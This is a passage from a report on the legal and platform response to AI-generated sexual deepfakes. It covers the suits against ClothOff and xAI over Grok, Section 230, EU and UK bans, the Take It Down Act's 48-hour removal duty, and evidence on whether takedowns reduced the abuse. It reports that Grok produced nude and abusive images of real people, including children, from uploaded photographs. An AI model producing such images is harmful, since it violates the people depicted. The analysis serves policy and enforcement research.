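A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets victims and public lawyers sue companies that knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography service, for example by hosting it or processing its payments. A company that keeps serving such a site for 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to be acting knowingly. Because the law targets services whose main purpose is sexual deepfakes, it doesn't affect Photoshop and does little about Grok.

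Australia relies on its online safety regulator, eSafety. Since December 2024, an industry standard has required high-risk AI image services to prevent their use for making child abuse material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudification sites had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The company withdrew from Australia that November. The same month, eSafety announced that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps against misuse. The government also promised in September 2025 to legislate against nudification tools directly.

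### Cases against dedicated sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen nudification websites. The sites had received 200 million visits in six months. California had no ban on nudification tools then, so Chiu used the state's unfair competition law, which lets a city sue a business for practices that break other laws, including those on child pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

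By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. The case showed that government lawyers could act against the tools without a new law if they could find the owners.

ClothOff, one of the best-known nudification services, has been harder to reach. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued it with help from a legal clinic at Yale. A boy at her school had allegedly used the service on a photograph of her taken when she was 14. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believed that people in Belarus ran it. Three months later, the lawyers were still trying to deliver the court papers. Also in October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, on the ground that the service was using people's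 photographs unlawfully.

The operators of dedicated tools have almost no legal defence on the merits, so the main difficulty in all these cases is enforcement. A judgment would be easier to enforce against xAI, which has a known address and plenty of money, but harder to win because xAI has serious legal arguments.

### Suing xAI over Grok's design

Five children have brought a class action in California alleging that people used Grok to turn photographs of them into child abuse material. Two Arkansas families have sued over similar images of their daughters. A British member of parliament has sued over fakes that showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. The Minnesota attorney general's memorandum lists these cases and notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

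Many such claims borrow from the law on dangerous products. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual fakes of her, her lawyer argued that Grok was "not a reasonably safe product". In most American states, a claimant who makes a design claim must show roughly four things:

1. The defendant supplied a product.
2. The design created a foreseeable risk, which can include foreseeable misuse.
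3. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
4. The defect caused the injury.

The second point should be easy to prove for Grok, at least for pictures made after the first complaints became public. On the third, claimants can cite rival chatbots with stronger safeguards. They can also cite the restrictions that xAI introduced in January, but American courts do not normally accept a later repair as evidence that the original design was defective, because that would discourage repairs. They may accept it if the company denies that the safer design was feasible.

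xAI can dispute the first point by arguing that an AI model is a service or a form of speech and not a product. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, but the parties settled before a trial. On the fourth, xAI can say that the injury came from the user who asked for the picture. That defence is much weaker when the misuse was predictable, since preventing predictable misuse is the purpose of the alternative design.

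A design claim against Photoshop would probably have failed because nobody could have described a version that stopped fake nudes and still worked as an editor.

Regulators can examine a tool's design without waiting for an injured person to sue. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster. They blocked Grok that month and restored access within weeks, after X promised better safeguards.

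### Platform immunity in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. If a man makes a fake in Photoshop and uploads it to X, the victim can sue him but usually not X.

Section 230 protects companies only for information that comes from someone else. A company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content is not immune. When Grok generates a nude body and posts it from its own account, xAI seems at least partly responsible for creating it, because the user supplied only a photograph and a few words, and neither contained the harmful part of the picture.

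xAI's best reply is that it provides a neutral tool. Courts have used that phrase for features such as a blank search box, which do not make a website responsible for what users do with them. This may be why xAI called Grok a "neutral tool" when it sued a user in July 2026. But a search box does not draw anything. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and inventing the nudity looks like a clear example.

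Design claims offer another way around Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap after their sons died in a high-speed crash, alleging that a Snapchat feature displaying the user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The appeals court let the case proceed because it concerned Snap's design rather than anything a user had posted.

App stores and search engines are in a much stronger legal position than xAI because other companies made the apps they list. A woman whose colleague found a nudification app in a store would probably fail if she sued the store for listing it.

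### Three tools under EU and UK law

The British column in this table is based on the assumptions that the offence is in force and that courts limit it to tools made or adapted for the purpose.

| Tool | EU ban | UK tool offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudification site | Forbidden, unless it reliably establishes the consent of the person depicted | Crime to make, supply or offer it |
| Chatbot with weak safeguards | Forbidden if it predictably produces realistic nudes of real people | Probably no crime, but Online Safety Act duties will apply |
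| Downloadable open model made for general use | Depends on the safeguards and on how much a user must change | Probably no crime for the original developer |
| The same model, retrained to undress people and shared online | Forbidden | Crime to adapt or supply it |

EU and UK law differ most on chatbots. The EU judges a chatbot by what it predictably does, so weak safeguards can be enough for a violation, while the UK offence, on this reading, depends on what the tool is for. Neither law would do much about a chatbot that refuses to produce nudity but edits photos of any woman on request to show her in a bikini.

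Open models are the hardest case because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw downloaded copies. AlgorithmWatch warned that an unclear ban could harm open-source AI. In response, the EU text holds developers to what is reasonable given how they released the system. Köver explains that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

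This seems a fair way to divide responsibility when a user has to retrain the model to remove the safeguard, but less clearly so when a small change to a settings file is enough. The developer might call that change a modification, while a regulator might say that a safeguard anyone can switch off was never adequate. The AI Act also treats a model as only a component of an AI system, so a developer who publishes a model file without a program for using it could argue that the ban does not apply.

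Even a clear answer would affect only future releases. Someone who downloaded a suitable model in 2023 can keep using it at home without a supplier, just as someone with an old copy of Photoshop can.

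## Whether laws and takedowns have reduced the abuse

Nobody has yet shown that a law or a takedown has reduced the number of fake nudes people make or share. Most of the new laws are too recent to judge, and the best study covers a period before they had much force. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. MrDeepFakes closed a week later, and its operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the bill.

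### Three other sites after MrDeepFakes closed

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro looked for changes in activity on sites similar to MrDeepFakes. Activity should have fallen if the law had frightened people who share fakes, and risen if MrDeepFakes users had moved to those sites. They counted weekly posts between November 2024 and September 2025 on 4chan's board for adult requests and on two pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

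A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because a whole site can grow or shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with fakes. They therefore compared each section for fakes with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of the same site's other pornographic sections. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the weekly posts in those other sections, the blend is

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A program chooses the weights that make S follow the fakes section as closely as possible before April 28. After that date, S stands for what would have happened without the two events, and the gap between the real count and S is the estimated effect. Suppose that a blend of 60 percent of one section and 40 percent of another matched the fakes section all winter. If those two sections then have 1,000 and 1,500 posts in a week, the blend predicts 1,200 posts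 of fakes, and a real count of 1,900 would mean a gap of 700.

To see whether chance could produce such gaps, Cuevas and Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had affected it instead. They then ranked the 27 sections by how much worse the blend fitted after April 28 than before. By chance alone, any given section would have a 1 in 27 probability of ranking first.

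| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
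| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |

Some of these rises are large. The gap on Website A is about half the section's average weekly posts over the whole period, and the gap on 4chan is about a third. Cuevas and Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1 percent were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives and classmates.

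Former MrDeepFakes uploaders cannot easily explain the rise on Website A. An extra 111 contributors a week adds up to more than 2,500 over the 23 weeks after the House vote, but Han and colleagues had earlier counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. Some former MrDeepFakes viewers may have started to post, and anyone who returns after two months without posting is counted as newly active again. Even so, the section was probably growing for other reasons too.

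The main difficulty is that the House vote and the closure came a week apart, so Cuevas and Ribeiro could measure only their combined effect. The two may have worked in opposite directions. If fear of the law had cut Website A's posts by 300 a week while people leaving MrDeepFakes added 1,000, the gap would be 700, close to the one they found. In that case the law would have reduced posting, but the result would not show it.

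The dates do not fit well either. Posts on Website A began to rise above the blend in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, but people who expect a crackdown have no obvious reason to post more. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25 and returned only three days before the vote, so the board's rise overlaps with the site's recovery. The 4chan result also has a 1 in 10 chance of being luck, because there were only ten sections to rank, and most researchers would not accept that as significant.

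A more general problem is that the other sections mostly contain ordinary pornography. AI tools improved during 2025, which would have led to more fakes but not more amateur photographs. The blend would not reflect that growth, so the gap would look like an effect of the two events. Website B's "AI-generated" tag may also include pictures of invented people, and users may have moved pictures there from the "Celebrities" tag.

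Cuevas and Ribeiro write that the Act's passage caused the increases on Website B and 4chan, but their evidence is not strong enough to show this. A much safer conclusion is that activity on these sites did not collapse. They also studied the law's passage more than its enforcement, since the first conviction came in April 2026 and platforms had no duty to remove anything until that May.

People have moved to other sites after earlier bans and shutdowns. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. That same year, two large sites for sex advertisements shut down within two weeks of Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Ribeiro cite research finding that, within months, there were more such advertisements than before and more people were visiting sites outside American jurisdiction.

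### The 48-hour removal duty

A 2024 experiment suggests that a legal duty can make a platform act quickly. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the pictures reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. American law can make a platform liable for ignoring a copyright complaint, whereas no federal law then required X to act on reports of non-consensual nudity. The test was small and covered one platform, but the pictures were alike, so the type of report very probably made the difference.

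Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images. A platform must take down the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (2026), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the Act. The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* also lists messaging and gaming services. Email and internet access providers are exempt.

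The person depicted, or someone acting for her, has to sign the request, say where the picture is and state that she did not consent to its publication. If the platform does nothing for 48 hours, she can complain to the FTC on a dedicated website, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). She cannot sue the platform under the Act, but the FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. The FTC (2026) also suggests that platforms give each request a number and send updates, which would help someone who has to report dozens of pictures.

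Civil-liberties groups fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures. Even campaigners at the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative opposed the removal duty because they expected people to misuse it. Platforms do have an incentive to err toward removal, because the Act protects them when they remove a lawful picture in good faith and does not require them to offer the poster an appeal. Suppose a moderator is 95 percent sure that a picture is lawful. If the agency imposed the full $53,088 penalty for every mistake, leaving the picture up would have an expected cost of 5 percent of that, or about $2,650, while taking it down would cost the platform almost nothing.

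People who publish nudity lawfully, such as adult performers and artists, are probably the most exposed to false reports. Politicians could also use the procedure against satire. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. There seem to be no published figures yet on how many lawful pictures platforms have removed under the Act. Somebody outside the companies would have to check a sample of removals to produce them.

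The duty to remove copies works better against manual fakes than AI ones, because a new version from an app does not count as an identical copy and needs another request. Britain plans to go further by using hash-matching to block flagged pictures from being uploaded again, according to Digital Watch. Hash-matching gives each picture a digital fingerprint that platforms can compare with new uploads. Depending on the method, it can catch a cropped or resized copy, but it will not match a new fake with a newly generated body.

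The duty to remove images on request would probably make little difference on the three sites in the forum study. Website A ignored removal requests and offered no way to make one. Website B already seemed to comply with many requests. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. The duty matters more on large social networks, where a woman's colleagues and family are likely to see a fake and where the company can be located and fined.

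British law now also sets a 48-hour limit, but Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU has no fixed deadline. When they searched for members of the European Parliament, they found live fakes of eight, all women, and 26 who still had results from websites that had lost their domains. A dead link does much less harm than a picture, so those 26 cases are partly a sign of success, but strangers who search for a politician's name can still learn that such pictures existed.

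In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC's template for the letters says that they are not formal findings that the companies broke the law. A removal process is of limited use on a site that returns the picture privately, since the person depicted rarely knows it was there. The requirement to have one is useful mainly because it gives the FTC a reason to fine companies that American law does not otherwise forbid from offering the tool.

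### Arrests and police work

Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions against people accused of publishing fakes in large numbers. About a year after it became law, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two people who had allegedly posted thousands of fakes of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The domain seizure in June 2026, the first under the Act, needed investigators in three countries. That effort is worthwhile for a very large site, but no police force could do the same for every student who uses an app to make fakes of classmates.

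*Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI also makes it harder to work out who made a picture. It compares four imagined cases before and after AI. In one, a man secretly films himself having sex with his partner and posts the video after they separate. The flat, his tattoos and the data stored in the file all point to him. If he instead makes a fake from her public photographs, none of these clues exists, and anyone with an internet connection could have made it.

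In another case, extortionists used to have to coax a nude picture out of the victim, often over several platforms, which gave them many chances to make a revealing mistake. Now they can use an app to make a fake nude from a public photograph and send the threat in their first message. Voyeurs no longer have to be near the victim, where a camera or a witness might catch them. Only the fourth case, sending unsolicited sexual pictures, changes little.

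Wyss and colleagues add that AI leaves new traces. A nudification service may hold the uploaded photograph, payment records and the user's internet address, and the user's phone may contain the app and the finished picture. But police usually have to suspect somebody before they know which phone to search or which company to ask, so these traces help more to prove a case than to start one. James Strahler, for example, had many AI tools on his phone, but he had also been calling and messaging his victims.

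The argument is plausible, but it relies on invented cases and mostly compares AI fakes with real recordings. Like an AI fake, a Photoshop composite does not show the maker's flat or tattoos, and someone who edits at home leaves no upload on a company's server. An app user may therefore leave more evidence than a manual faker did. But manual editing took skill, which narrowed the list of suspects. Suppose 200 people have access to a woman's photographs. If 1 percent could make a convincing fake by hand and 90 percent could use an app, the number of possible makers rises from 2 to 180.

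Whether the extra evidence helps depends on the company that holds it. Reports from xAI have led to arrests, but an operator that hides behind offshore companies is unlikely to answer a police request.

### The first day of the EU ban

When the EU's ban began on December 2, 2026, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). NewsIreland.EU reported that the tenth, whose terms applied Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

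A site can stay online and still obey the ban if it reliably establishes consent, so Mantzarlis tested the sites' safeguards. Most consisted of a box to tick or a pop-up warning. Mantzarlis gave ten sites a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test has an unavoidable weakness, because nobody's consent was missing and a site could claim that it would have refused a real woman's photograph. It is hard to see, though, how the site would have known the difference. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

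One day is far too short to judge the ban. The result shows only that operators did not shut down voluntarily, which was predictable. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million, so even perfect enforcement would leave most of their visits unaffected.

That total cannot show whether earlier measures worked, because the earlier traffic counts covered different lists of sites. The evidence about ClothOff is better. Indicator found that its main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average before June. Closing MrDeepFakes, which distributed finished fakes, did not stop people from using a tool to make new ones.

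### Which measures stop casual users

Other measures try to make the tools harder to find, pay for or keep online. They are likely to affect a curious teenager differently from someone who has made fakes for years. The last two columns of this table are judgements, because nobody has measured how each group responds.

| Measure | Result so far | Casual user | Committed user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
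| Removing apps from stores | Searches for "undress" apps found none by June 2026 | Loses a familiar source | Uses a website or a private model |
| Banning advertisements | Advertisements kept appearing | Would be tempted less often | Already knows the tools |
| Refusing card payments | Sites found other routes | May give up if asked to pay | Learns another way to pay |
| Withdrawing hosting | Closed MrDeepFakes, but most tools stayed online | Has to look for another site | Follows the community elsewhere |
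| Blocking sites nationally | No measured result | Probably gives up fairly often | Gets round the block |

The trade looks most vulnerable in its dependence on hosting companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it studied used Cloudflare for delivery and protection, and 28 used Vercel. It had no evidence that either company knew what the sites were doing. If both withdrew, about three-quarters of the sites would have to find a replacement. But the sites' software makes it easy to move, so the companies would have to act together and keep acting. In December 2026, Mantzarlis found that leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google.

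Companies that host AI models can hinder more skilled users. Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, adopted a policy against models of real people, which Medeiros and colleagues cite as evidence that hosts can act effectively. People on 4chan then had to rely more on temporary file-sharing services, where they exchanged 156 likeness files of 141 famous women between June and November 2025. Many of the forum's users knew about the new laws but were not worried by them. Another host, Hugging Face, bans non-consensual sexual images, but The Next Web reports that only 3 percent of the hosted tools AI Forensics audited there checked their own output.

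Payment companies can do less to stop someone who wants a single picture, because six of the ten sites in Mantzarlis's test produced a nude without charging. They can still reduce what an operator earns from regular customers. But Cuevas and Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency when it lost ordinary card payments in May 2025. Many nudification sites already accept cryptocurrency.

Advertising rules have done little to stop the promotion of nudification apps because companies have enforced them poorly. Marsh reports that Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and is suing one advertiser, but Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025, and Mantzarlis found more a year later. A ban on paid advertisements also does not stop accounts from posting links themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue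 reports that 3,674 accounts on X posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times between November 2025 and April 2026.

Digital Watch reports that Britain intends to have internet providers block sites that refuse to comply with its rules. Previous rules did not keep the tools out. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the 181 sites on the Institute's list were accessible from Britain, and only two of those checked users' ages, although British law had required pornography sites to do so since July 2025. Blocking by internet providers is more promising than a rule that an offshore company can ignore, because it does not depend on the operator's cooperation. But the blocks will need constant updating, because one operator can run the same service under several addresses.

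App stores have produced the clearest improvement. After the Tech Transparency Project published its first investigation in January 2026, Apple and Google deleted most of the apps it had identified. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find many nudification apps in both stores using ordinary search terms. In June, the same searches found none. Their absence from these results should deter some casual users, particularly teenagers who would not trust an unknown website. But face-swap apps and photo editors that can undress people remain in the stores under other descriptions. The searches also cannot show whether former app users stopped or moved to a website. Surveying teenagers before and after a removal about which tools they had used could answer that.
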